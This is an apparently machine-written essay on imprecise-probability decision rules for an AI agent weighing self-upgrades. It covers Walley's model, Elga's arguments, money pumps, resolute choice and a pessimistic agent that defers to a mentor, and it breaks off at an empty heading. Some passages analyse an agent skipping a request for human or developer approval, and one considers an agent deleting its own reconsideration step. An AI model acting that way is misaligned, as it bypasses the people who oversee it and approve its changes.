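Suppose 100 upgrades succeed in a row. One distribution in the credal set assigned probability 1 from the start to a failure rate of 0.99 for upgrades of this kind. Under that distribution, the successes were extraordinary luck and the next upgrade still has a failure probability of 0.99. Another assigned probability 1 to a rate of 0.999. Removing all such distributions does not help, because others are arbitrarily close to certainty, and any finite record leaves some of them almost unchanged. The range of failure probabilities for the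 next upgrade therefore stays at 0 to 1. An agent using MMEU or Bewley's rule would refuse the upgrade forever, and one using E-admissibility would always be free to accept or refuse.

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a set of priors that starts out just as undecided about the next case but does learn. His example is a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown. The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, named after the family of probability distributions it uses, limits how stubborn each member can be. Every member behaves as if it had already seen s imaginary cases, a share t of which were failures. All members have the same s, but t can take any value between 0 and 1. After n real cases, a of them failures, a member's probability that the next case fails is

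(a + st)/(n + s).

The lowest value is a/(n + s), as t approaches 0, and the highest is (a + s)/(n + s), as t approaches 1. Before any real cases, the range runs from 0 to 1. If there have been n successes and no failures, and s = 2, the upper failure probability is

2/(n + 2).

After 18 successes the upper bound is exactly 0.10. After 19 it is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is below the break-even probability. Upgrading now has the higher expected value under every probability in the set, so the agent should upgrade under E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance, MMEU and Bewley's rule. An agent using minimax regret needs only nine successes, because the midpoint of its range is 1/(n + 2). In general, the upper bound falls below p* when n is greater than sL/G. If the loss were 999 times the gain, the agent would need 1,999 successes.

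Walley's model also avoids a problem with the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. Laplace's *rule of succession*, which follows from a uniform prior over the failure rate, gives a failure probability of 1/(n + 2) after n successes, or about 0.048 after 19. But if the agent distinguishes ten kinds of failure and treats all eleven outcomes alike, the corresponding rule gives (0 + 10)/(19 + 11), or one third. A maximizer would upgrade under the first description and refuse under the second. Merging or splitting categories makes no difference in Walley's model, as Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, so the upper bound is 2/21 under both descriptions.

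Walley's model also distinguishes a guess made without data from an estimate based on many cases. An agent with a uniform prior assigns failure a probability of one half both before it has seen any cases and after it has seen 100 successes and 100 failures. In Walley's model with s = 2, the probability of failure ranges from 0 to 1 before any cases and from about 0.495 to 0.505 after those 200 cases.

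The agent still has to choose s. Bernard interprets it as the number of cases needed to halve the width of the range. Walley recommended a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). One argument for a value of at least 1 is that the range then agrees with confidence limits calculated without a prior.

| Successes, with no failures | Upper failure probability, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
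|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.345 |
| 91 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.099 |

Engineers have found that small values of s give the data too much weight. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) considered a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures. Thirty-five involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. With s = 2, these records reduced the upper probability that a failure involves all four components by a factor of 19. Troffaes and colleagues considered this reduction far too large to infer from an absence of cases. They suggest an upper value for s of about 10, which reduces the probability by a factor of 4.6. The analyst can choose s by asking how many single-component failures it should take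 to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure.

Their version of the model also lets an analyst start from a narrower range. If the agent in the running example began with an upper bound of 0.30, it would need five successes to bring that bound below 0.10 with s = 2, and 21 with s = 10. Five successes seem like little evidence on which to risk a loss of 90.

More information can also widen the range. Suppose the agent knows that 5 percent of upgrades of a certain kind fail, then learns which of two tools wrote the code for this one, but knows nothing about how the choice of tool is related to failure. Either tool might have produced all the failures, so the failure rate among upgrades written by this tool could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if the agent had learned that the other tool wrote the code. Statisticians call this *dilation*. In *When Ignorance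 is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give the example of a doctor who learns a patient's address without knowing how addresses are related to disease. They prove that if the relation is completely unknown, ignoring such information gives the best worst-case guarantee. An MMEU agent that updates every member of its set would refuse an upgrade it was about to install just because it learned which tool wrote the code.

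### Which successes are comparable

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) traces the problem of learning from a run of successes to Hume and Laplace, and describes it as a benchmark for any method of learning from data. In its standard form, the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Walley's formula similarly requires the cases to be random samples from one population, or at least *exchangeable*, which means that the agent considers every ordering of the same results equally probable.

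An agent's own upgrades are rarely like that. It will probably have made its smaller and safer changes first, so its record may be perfect until it reaches the dangerous ones. If 19 changes to a learning rate succeeded and the next upgrade replaces the learning algorithm, the agent would hardly treat the twentieth case as interchangeable with the third. Each successful edit also changes the agent that receives the next one. And installing one edit on 19 copies is closer to one case than to 19, because the copies share any flaw in the edit.

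The record may also leave out failures. An edit that destroyed an agent or its ability to keep records would not appear in it, and an edit that only weakened the agent's response to correction might appear as a success.

These doubts can change the decision of an agent that has only just reached the threshold. If each of the 19 earlier changes counts as nine tenths of a comparable case, the total is 17.1 and the upper bound is about 0.105, so the agent should no longer upgrade under MMEU or Bewley's rule. If only four of the changes are comparable and the rest are irrelevant, the upper bound is 0.33.

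Walley's model determines how much to conclude from a given number of comparable cases, but the agent still has to choose the reference class, as a maximizer does. The agent could include cases that its developers or other systems have recorded, which would help with failures that the upgraded system does not survive, though those other systems may differ from it.

### Elga's case for sharp credences

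If the range of probabilities remains wide, E-admissibility and maximality permit both upgrading and keeping the current system. Critics think rules this permissive fail to guide the choice. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have precise, or "sharp", probabilities, because no acceptable rule connects imprecise ones to action.

Elga imagines two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent cares only about money and knows that it will be offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B, without learning anything about H in between. Accepting both bets guarantees $5 and refusing both yields nothing, so he concludes that a rational agent accepts at least one.

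An agent with a sharp probability always accepts at least one of the bets, because it accepts A if the probability of H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Suppose instead that the agent's range for H is 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so under E-admissibility or maximality the agent may refuse A and then refuse B. MMEU requires it to refuse both if it considers each bet separately. Soares's Percy would have bought his two tickets as a pair, but this agent is offered its bets one at a time.

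A defender could choose a stricter rule, such as evaluating bets by the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is 0.45, so the agent would accept both bets, as an agent using minimax regret would. Elga objects that this removes the reason for having a range. It would be strange for evidence too vague to fix a probability of 0.45 to oblige the agent to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. In a later correction, Elga adds that midpoint agents do not always bet as if they had a sharp probability, which makes their position worse.

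Another possible defence is that the agent's choices narrow its range of probabilities. Refusing A would eliminate every probability below 0.6, and the agent would then accept B. Elga replies that choosing a raincoat would then make someone more confident of rain, although the choice is no evidence about the weather. Narrowing the range this way would be dangerous for self-upgrades. The agent in the running example would rule out every failure probability above 0.10 by installing the new algorithm, and it might then stop looking for faults when it most needed to find them.

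The agent might instead plan to accept B if it refuses A, or judge whole sequences of choices as well as single ones. Elga objects to both proposals by comparing an agent that has refused A with one that was never offered A. Both are now offered B, and they have the same possible winnings and the same beliefs. If they care only about money, he argues, rationality cannot require the first to accept B while allowing the second to refuse it.

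### Replies, and what to do with a permission

Levi accepted the conclusion Elga finds absurd. According to Elga, Levi thought that an agent may act on one permissible probability in one choice and another in the next, and that forbidding this would make judgments of probability too rigid. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga does not prove his claim. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like the lack of an exact boundary between bald and not bald.

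Elga's argument is weaker against a permissive rule for a single upgrade than against one for bets, because it needs two bets that offset each other and a self-upgrade ordinarily has no such counterpart. His conclusion also gives the agent limited guidance. Elga says that the same evidence may permit several sharp probabilities, so in the running example one rational agent could upgrade while another with the same evidence did not. Sharpness requires each agent to keep using its own number in its next decision. This is an advantage, since an agent with gaps in its preferences may otherwise lose by a series of choices that each seemed acceptable, but it does not settle whether the agent should install this upgrade.

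Nehring also asks what is wrong with filling the gaps in an agent's preferences arbitrarily, given that the agent has to act anyway. He answers with a version of Pascal's wager. A man called Blaise can live a religious life, worth +9 if God exists and −1 if not, or a secular one, worth −10 if God exists and 0 if not. The religious life is better if the probability that God exists is above 5 percent, and Blaise's probabilities range from 0 to 10 percent. His friend Denis suggests that he follow his inclination, and Blaise chooses the religious life.

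Suppose there are 40 possible gods, at most one of whom exists, and each rewards only its own followers. A follower of the wrong god gets −11. Blaise is completely ignorant about which god exists, if any, so each faith is best under some probability he allows. But he has no reason to pick one faith over another, and picking at random has an expected utility of −10.5 if some god exists and −1 if none does. The secular life is better in both cases. Nehring concludes that Blaise should live a secular life, because an arbitrary choice of faith would rest on a hope in one god that he can justify no better than hope in any other.

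The same could happen to an agent with 40 candidate designs, each suited to a different environment it might encounter. E-admissibility permits all of them, and an agent that installs whichever it happens to consider first may do worse than if it had kept its present design. An agent therefore needs to examine both which options are permitted and how it will choose among them.

Levi's own theory includes such a step. The agent may choose among the E-admissible options by applying further standards that depend on its values. If it values security, it could choose the option with the best worst case, which in the running example is to keep its design. Elga quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld on people who refuse bets on both sides of a question. Seidenfeld was unsure whether refusing was cowardice but was "sure that cowards may be rational".

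When its rule permits two options, a program still has to take one of them, so its design includes a tie-break whether or not the designers intended one. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to install the same upgrade, until the upgrade is installed. After five days there is a 97 percent chance that it has upgraded, although its evidence has not changed. If the program instead keeps its present design whenever both options are permitted, it follows Bewley's rule in this choice, and reconsidering will not change its decision until the evidence changes.

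## Sequences of upgrade decisions and changes of mind

An agent that makes a series of upgrade decisions learns things between decisions. Sometimes it should change its plans as a result, for instance when it finds a bug in a design it planned to install. But an agent that uses MMEU may know beforehand that it will drop a plan no matter what it learns.

Suppose an agent has two new designs for its memory and knows that exactly one works. The probability c that the first design works could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Installing a design costs 0.50 and returns 1.10 if it works, the same amounts as for Sir Percy's tickets. The agent can install at most one design, and its developers will toss a fair coin to decide which one to offer.

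If the agent commits itself before the toss to installing whichever design it gets, its expected utility is

0.5(1.10c − 0.50) + 0.5(1.10(1 − c) − 0.50) = 0.05.

The unknown c cancels out, so this plan is worth 0.05 under every probability in the credal set. The other plans have lower worst-case values.

| Plan | Lowest expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|
| Install either design | +0.05 |
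| Install only the first | −0.03 |
| Install only the second | −0.03 |
| Refuse both | 0 |

Then the coin lands, and the developers offer the first design. Installing it is now worth 1.10c − 0.50, which is −0.06 in the worst case, c = 0.4, so the agent refuses. If they offer the second design, the worst case is c = 0.6, which also gives −0.06, and the agent refuses again. It ends up with 0 however the coin lands. Before the toss, it would therefore give up as much as 0.05 to decide without seeing the coin, or to bind its later self to the plan. An agent that can edit its own code could do this by deleting the step in which it reconsiders, though it might prefer to install a different decision rule.

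MMEU gives opposite answers before and after the coin toss. One could object that the uncertainty doesn't cancel, because the agent will install only one design and the coin doesn't make that design safer. This is a reason to judge the offer after the toss instead of before it, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between MMEU's two answers.

An agent that commits itself in advance can still be averse to ambiguity. If the developers were going to offer only the first design, committing to install it would have a worst case of −0.06, so the agent would not commit. The plan to install either design is attractive because each works exactly when the other fails, as might happen with two repairs based on opposite diagnoses of the same fault.

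A maximizer doesn't have this conflict. If it puts c at 0.42, the first design is worth −0.038 and the second +0.138, so it plans to install only the second and does the same after the toss. A minimax-regret agent installs either design here, because the midpoint of its range, 0.5, is above the break-even point of about 0.455. It can change its mind in other cases, as it did after drawing "upgrade" in its own lottery. Under the smooth model, with equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6, the agent commits before the toss but refuses afterwards if α is above about 9.7.

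### Dilation and unwelcome information

Before the toss, the probability that the agent will get a working design is 0.5c + 0.5(1 − c), which is exactly 0.5. After the toss, it is c or 1 − c, so it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. This is dilation, the same effect that made an agent less certain about an upgrade when it learned which tool had written the code.

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat a more extreme example from Walley. A fair coin is tossed twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two might always match, or always differ. At the start, the probability that the second toss lands heads is one half. Once you have seen the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Grünwald and Halpern consider this kind of widening, called dilation, quite reasonable as a description of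 what you know, but it causes trouble when you also choose by the worst case.

Expected-utility maximizers have a guarantee against this trouble. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never expects to do worse by learning something before it decides. If the agent will learn which one of several propositions E is true, then

Σ p(E) × (highest expected utility of any option, given E) ≥ highest expected utility of any option now.

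After learning E, the agent can still take the option it would have taken before, and sometimes it can find a better one. The theorem assumes that the information is free, that it changes neither the options nor the agent's utilities, and that the agent is certain it will *conditionalize*. An agent conditionalizes if, after learning E, its probability for a claim A is its old probability for A and E together divided by its old probability for E. An MMEU agent meets most of these conditions, but it does not maximize expected utility. In the two-design example, it expects 0.05 without the information and 0 with it.

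Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, applies this to a model of an AI that can act, do nothing, or propose an action to a human and let her decide. In his example, an assistant called Rob is trying to maximize Alice's utility and could book her an expensive hotel. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely for the hotel, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Alice decides, she approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking her is worth 18. Neth argues that an AI with imprecise credences might not ask, because it might not value learning.

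That worry applies if Rob keeps the final decision after hearing Alice's answer. In the simplest version of the model, Alice's decision is final and she never makes a mistake, so asking her turns out at least as well as booking or doing nothing, whatever she wants. An MMEU agent would therefore ask too. The two rules can recommend different choices when communication is unreliable, a case Neth also considers. Suppose the possible values run from −10 to 90, so that booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 if Rob always understands the answer. If he misunderstands a share e of her answers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. A maximizer that puts e at 1 percent still asks. An MMEU agent that thinks e could be as high as 5 percent values asking at about 38.5, so it books without asking. An agent deciding whether to submit an upgrade for its developers' approval could reason the same way.

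An expected utility maximizer may also have reason to refuse free information. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and that an agent that knows it is a physical system should allow for faults in how it updates. If it gives any nonzero probability to failing to conditionalize, there are situations in which it maximizes expected utility by not learning. An agent that has just replaced its own learning algorithm has more reason than most to doubt that it will conditionalize correctly.

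### When the imagined opponent moves

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains these changes of mind with a game against a bookmaker. In its main example, an agent predicts whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if it is wrong. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it observes another variable, X, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

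Before the observation, the plan with the best worst case is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which has an expected loss of 1/3. After the observation, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent gets the best worst case by tossing a fair coin to choose its prediction, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The difference grows as the agent's initial knowledge improves. If Y were 1 with probability 0.99, ignoring X would have an expected loss of 0.01, and the agent would still toss the coin after seeing X.

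In the first of two possible games, the bookmaker picks a probability function from the credal set before anyone observes X. The agent's best strategy is then to follow the plan it made in advance, even after seeing X. In the second game, the bookmaker also sees X and picks a probability function afterwards. The agent should then assume the worst-case probability function given each value of X, and plan from the start to do so. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the agent isn't really inconsistent as long as it is clear about which game it is playing. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookmaker learns it too and may make better use of it.

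The two memory designs belong to the game in which the bookmaker moves first. Somebody has already written the code, so the toss can't affect which design works, and the agent should install whichever one it gets. If an adversary could see how the coin landed and then tamper with the chosen design, refusing might be right. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that agents seldom face an actual bookmaker. Agents prepare for the worst because the credal set is all they know. But the analysis helps a designer decide whether an agent should keep to its plan. An agent that applies MMEU afresh after each observation behaves as if the bookmaker always moved last.

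Replacing the credal set with a convenient prior doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.45, and the agent puts a uniform prior on the possible relations between X and Y. It has seen one earlier case, in which both were 1, and X is 1 again in the next case. Grünwald and Halpern derive a formula by which its probability that Y is 1 rises to about 0.52, so one observation is enough to reverse its prediction. They find that with small samples, ignoring X gives a better worst case than updating such a prior.

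### Naive and sophisticated choice

How much an agent loses by changing its mind depends on whether it foresees the change. A *naive* agent starts on the plan that looks best now without checking whether it will carry the plan out. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how a naive agent can pay money and get nothing in return. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10. Under MMEU, a bet on black is worth 10/3, one on red 0, one on "black or yellow" 10/3, and one on "red or yellow" 20/3.

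The agent can have the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee for a deal in two stages. Under the deal, the agent wins 10 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, it learns that the ball isn't yellow and chooses whether to bet on black or red. A naive agent pays the fee and plans to bet on red, because that would give it the bet on "red or yellow", which it values more. Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. The probability of black is now between 1/3 and 1, so a bet on black is worth at least 10/3, while a bet on red may be worth nothing. The agent switches to black, so it has paid a fee for the bet on "black or yellow", which it could have had for free.

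A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the free bet. This avoids a result that is worse in every state, but the agent still does only half as well as it would if it could trust itself to bet on red. It would pay almost 10/3 for the same deal without the news about yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would consider this aversion to information irrational.

### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

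A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to give up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*) presents one that exploits a sophisticated agent. The argument applies to MMEU, the smooth model and many other rules, because it requires few assumptions about how the agent represents its uncertainty.

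It assumes that the agent can rank any two options, that its ranking is transitive, and that both remain true when it learns something. It also assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes don't change and that it knows what decisions lie ahead. Even a small penalty makes an option worse, but a preferred option stays preferred if the penalty is small enough. The remaining assumption about preferences, *Learning Elimination*, is that once the agent has ruled out some states, its ranking depends only on what the options yield in the remaining states.

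Let H be a proposition with clear evidence, such as that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a proposition with ambiguous evidence, such as that the first memory design works. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on H than on U, and would also rather bet against H than against U. Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U have the same truth value.

If the agent learns that H and U have the same truth value, bets on H and on U pay the same in every remaining state, as do bets against them, so the agent becomes indifferent within each pair. If it learns that they differ, a bet on U pays exactly when a bet against H would, and a bet against U pays exactly when a bet on H would. Preferring the bet on H to the bet on U is then the same as preferring the bet against U to the bet against H, so the agent can't keep both of its original preferences. For at least one of the two pairs,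 then, the agent can foresee that it will stop preferring the clear bet whichever answer it gets. Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal, and they count a change to indifference as one.

With c between 0.4 and 0.6, a prize worth 1 and a coin independent of the designs, an MMEU agent values the bets as follows.

| | Before learning | After learning "same" | After learning "different" |
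|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bet on the first design | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The probability of heads becomes c if the answer is "same" and 1 − c if it is "different", so the coin is now as ambiguous as the design.

The pump has three decision points. The agent starts with a bet on heads that is worth 0.49 after a penalty of 0.01.

1. The agent can accept a further penalty of 0.01, which leaves it with a bet worth 0.48 and ends the sequence. Otherwise it goes on and learns whether the answer is "same" or "different".
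2. If the answer is "same", it can keep its bet on heads or swap it for a bet on the first design with no penalty.
3. If the answer is "different", it has the same choice.

At both later points, the bet on heads is worth 0.39 and the bet on the design is worth 0.40, so the agent would swap. It foresees this at the first point, where it also values the bet on the design at 0.40, so it accepts the further penalty and keeps 0.48 rather than going on. But it could have kept 0.49 by going on and then refusing to swap. It would accept a penalty of almost 0.09 to avoid the information.

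A maximizer that put c at 0.45 would continue. If the answer was "same", it would swap for a bet worth 0.45, and if it was "different", it would keep a bet worth 0.54. The average is 0.495, slightly more than the 0.49 it started with.

Foresight saved Al-Najjar and Weinstein's agent from a dominated choice, but here it is why the agent pays. Elga and Gustafsson give another sequence in which an agent without foresight also loses out. The agent starts with a bet on the design worth 0.41 and swaps it for the bet on heads worth 0.49. After learning the answer, it swaps again for a bet on the design worth 0.40, when it could have kept the one worth 0.41.

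Earlier arguments needed stronger assumptions. Seidenfeld's 1988 result relied on a demanding form of backward induction, in which an agent works out its last choice first and expects to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent chooses rationally at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. Epstein and Le Breton proved in 1993 that an agent that satisfies dynamic consistency and a modified version of Savage's axioms must have a single probability function. Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't use those axioms. But it doesn't cover agents who use ambiguity only to break ties, since any penalty, however small, would outweigh their aversion. It also requires an agent to rank options the same way whatever else is on the menu, so as it stands it doesn't apply to minimax regret.

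Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if it is irrational to be vulnerable to money pumps, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether it is. A defender might reply that nobody sets up money pumps in practice, but this reply is rather weak for self-upgrades. The agent with two memory designs lost 0.05 because it saw the coin before it decided, even though nobody was trying to exploit it. Tests and audits also provide information between decisions. A better reply is that occasional small losses may be acceptable in return for protection against badly wrong probabilities, but the defender has to show that the protection is worth more than the losses.

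### Keeping to the plan

A *resolute* agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. It installs whichever memory design it gets, and in the money pump it refuses every swap and keeps its 0.49. McClennen, Gauthier and Buchak have all used resolute choice to answer arguments of this kind. Sticking to a plan may also be easier for a program than for a person, because a program can store the plan and follow it without deciding again.

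Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a resolute agent must take sunk costs into account. Suppose that before a ball is drawn from the same urn, an agent can buy insurance that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. If the insurance costs 3, the best plan is to buy it and bet on red, which amounts to a bet on "red or yellow" and is worth 20/3 − 3 = 11/3. If it costs 4, the best plan is to decline it and bet on black, which is worth 10/3. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the insurance is worthless. Yet a resolute agent that paid 3 for it bets on red, while one that refused to pay 4 bets on black, even though both have the same evidence and the same two bets available.

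This behavior is strange, and Elga objected to something similar when he compared an agent that had refused a bet with one that had never been offered it. But it seems less serious than paying to avoid information. Each resolute agent gets what it wanted when it made its plan, and neither ends up with something it could have improved on in every state.

Self-upgrades raise further difficulties. The agent's choice can depend on when it makes its plan. If it plans after the toss, it will resolutely refuse a design that it would have installed if it had planned earlier. Plans also cover only what the agent thought of when it made them. If it discovers a new kind of failure, it has to make a new plan, and it needs some way to distinguish that situation from an ordinary change of mind. An upgrade to the approval layer might also remove the stored plan or the disposition to follow it, so the agent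 would have to check that both survive each change.

### Restricting the credal set

Epstein and Schneider proposed in 2003 that an agent avoid changes of mind by using only *rectangular* credal sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every probability function that combines one member's probabilities for the possible observations with, for each observation, any member's probabilities conditional on that observation. The conditional probabilities can come from a different member for each observation.

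Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any plan that has the best worst case after each observation also has the best worst case beforehand. If every member of the set also gives each observation a positive probability, a plan that is best at the start remains best after each observation. Epstein and Schneider's result covers the agent's whole ranking of plans, not only the best one. They show that if the agent prefers one plan to another whatever it learns, it also prefers that plan before learning anything.

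The credal set for the two memory designs isn't rectangular. In all its probability functions, the coin is independent of which design works, so c is the same however the coin lands. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add probability functions for which c is 0.4 if the coin picks the first design and 0.6 if it picks the second. Under such a function, the agent gets a working design with a probability of only 0.4 however the coin lands, so the plan to install whichever design the coin picks is worth −0.06. The agent now refuses before the toss as well as after it.

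An agent that enlarges its set of probability functions to make it rectangular no longer changes its mind, but only because it treats the coin as possibly linked to the designs, though it knows they are not linked. In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction example, the enlarged set contains every probability function, so the agent loses its knowledge that Y is 1 with a probability of 2/3. In the money pump, the coin becomes as ambiguous as the design from the start. The agent then values both bets at 0.40, so it is no longer averse to ambiguity in that comparison and has no preference to exploit. A set that is rectangular for one series of observations may also not be rectangular for another, and an agent can't always predict which tests its developers will run.

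The enlarged, rectangular set sometimes accurately describes what the agent knows. For example, the agent may have no idea how a test result relates to a hidden flaw, or an adversary may be able to respond to the result. In such cases, refusing in advance is no worse than refusing later.

### Letting excluded outcomes count

An agent could instead reject Learning Elimination and let outcomes that can no longer happen affect its preferences. After the coin picks the first memory design, the agent would still count what it would have received if the coin had picked the second. It would still value installing either one at 0.05, so it would go ahead. Unlike a resolute agent, it wouldn't have to act against its current preferences, which would still be about the whole plan. The update rule in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan for the worst case, works similarly.

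Elga and Gustafsson defend Learning Elimination with a lottery that draws one number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number is either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those numbers. A prize for number 300 no longer seems relevant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein likewise require updating to depend only on facts. If updating can depend on more than facts, two agents with identical evidence about a design may disagree about installing it because one of them could have been offered something else.

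A defender can answer that the prize for 300 matters to whether a policy was a good one, even though it can't affect what the ticket will now pay. This answer is more attractive to an agent's designer than to the agent in the middle of a decision, because the designer cares about how the policy does across all the situations it might meet. The agent also has to keep track of everything that might have happened, a list that grows long after many upgrades. Still, when the uncertain facts are already fixed and nobody can respond to the information, this approach or resolute choice seems better than a rectangular set, because the agent keeps the knowledge it has.

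### Pumps against gaps in preferences

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent can rank any two options, so their argument doesn't cover E-admissibility, maximality or Bewley's rule. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including the requirement that preferences be complete.

The pump for completeness uses three options: A, a slightly worse version A−, and B, which the agent ranks neither above nor below either of the other two. The agent starts with A. It may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B. It then has an option it considers worse than A.

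In the running example, suppose the agent can undo the upgrade before anything goes wrong, but loses 1 unit of value by doing so. Not upgrading is worth 0 and upgrading is worth between −20 and +8, so under E-admissibility the agent may upgrade. Undoing the upgrade is worth −1, which is also between −20 and +8, so the agent may then undo it and end up where it started, minus 1 unit. If it ignores past losses and considers each choice separately, it may repeat this ten times and lose 10 units.

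The agent's preferences don't require it to do this, because at each step it may also stay where it is. A stronger version of the argument adds a principle of precaution, which says that an agent should avoid any position from which it might permissibly make itself worse off, if reaching that position can't make it better off. Critics find the principle unconvincing because the agent controls its later choices and can decline the bad one.

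An agent can guarantee that it will decline by also following the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. When it upgrades, it turns down keeping its present design at a value of 0. It will therefore refuse to restore that design at a cost of 1, though it may still restore it for free. The agent keeps the gaps in its preferences and can't lose money in this way.

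Some defenders of expected utility reply that such an agent behaves as if it had complete preferences, since an observer could describe it as valuing upgrading at least as highly as keeping its current version. That may be true of any one series of choices. But the same agent could equally well have refused the upgrade at the start, and the observer would then have given it a different ranking. So the observer can fit a ranking to the agent's past choices but can't use it to predict the next choice that the agent's preferences don't settle.

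Bewley's rule blocks the pump without any memory of past offers. The agent moves only to options that are better under every probability in its set, so a series of moves can't bring it back to a worse version of where it began. The rule may also handle the two memory designs well, depending on what counts as the status quo after the toss. Before the toss, committing to install either design is better than refusing under every probability, so the agent commits. If that commitment then counts as the status quo, the agent keeps it after the toss, because refusing isn't better under every probability. If the status quo is the memory it already has, it refuses the design, as an MMEU agent does.

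The rule about options already turned down depends on an accurate record of them. A self-upgrade that altered the agent's memory could erase that record, and a new copy might start without one. The rule also needs an exception for cases where no remaining option is as good as one the agent turned down, because otherwise it would forbid all of them.

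## Agent designs that build in worst-case reasoning

MMEU is a rule for choosing once an agent has a set of probabilities. An agent that acts repeatedly also needs a way to form that set, revise it as evidence comes in, and choose sensibly when every option has a terrible worst case. Researchers have worked out these details for several idealized agents.

The simplest of these designs is the *robust Markov decision process*, developed by Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent takes an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state and action. In the robust version, the agent knows those probabilities only within some range and picks the policy with the best worst case. The standard methods let the worst-case probabilities vary separately for each state and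 action, which makes the set of possible probabilities rectangular, so the agent keeps to its plans. But Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that avoids kinds of failure it has never seen. They point out that the robust agent needs a reasonably accurate range for every state, including the disastrous ones, and can only get that by visiting them.

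### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Their agent starts with a possibly infinite list of *world-models*. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The agent gives every model a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

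An expected-utility maximizer would average over all the models. The pessimistic agent takes them in order of weight, heaviest first, until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. It then follows the policy π that maximizes

min over ν in the set of V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π if model ν is true.

Suppose the agent in the running example has two models of its new learning algorithm. The first has a weight of 0.8 and gives a failure probability of 0.02, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and gives 0.30. If β is 0.75, the first model has enough weight to reach β alone, so upgrading is worth +8 and the agent upgrades. If β is 0.95, the agent has to consider both models, so the worst case is −20 and it keeps its present design.

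So β determines which models stay in the set, a choice that was a serious difficulty for MMEU. A far-fetched model drops out if its weight is small enough, and new evidence can bring it back. The agent still needs prior weights, as it did under the smooth ambiguity model, and the cut-off is abrupt. With two models and a β of 0.95, the worse model has no effect on the agent's choice at a weight of 0.04 but can determine it at 0.06.

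A pessimistic agent seldom tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their current weights, and works out how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

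### What the theorems guarantee

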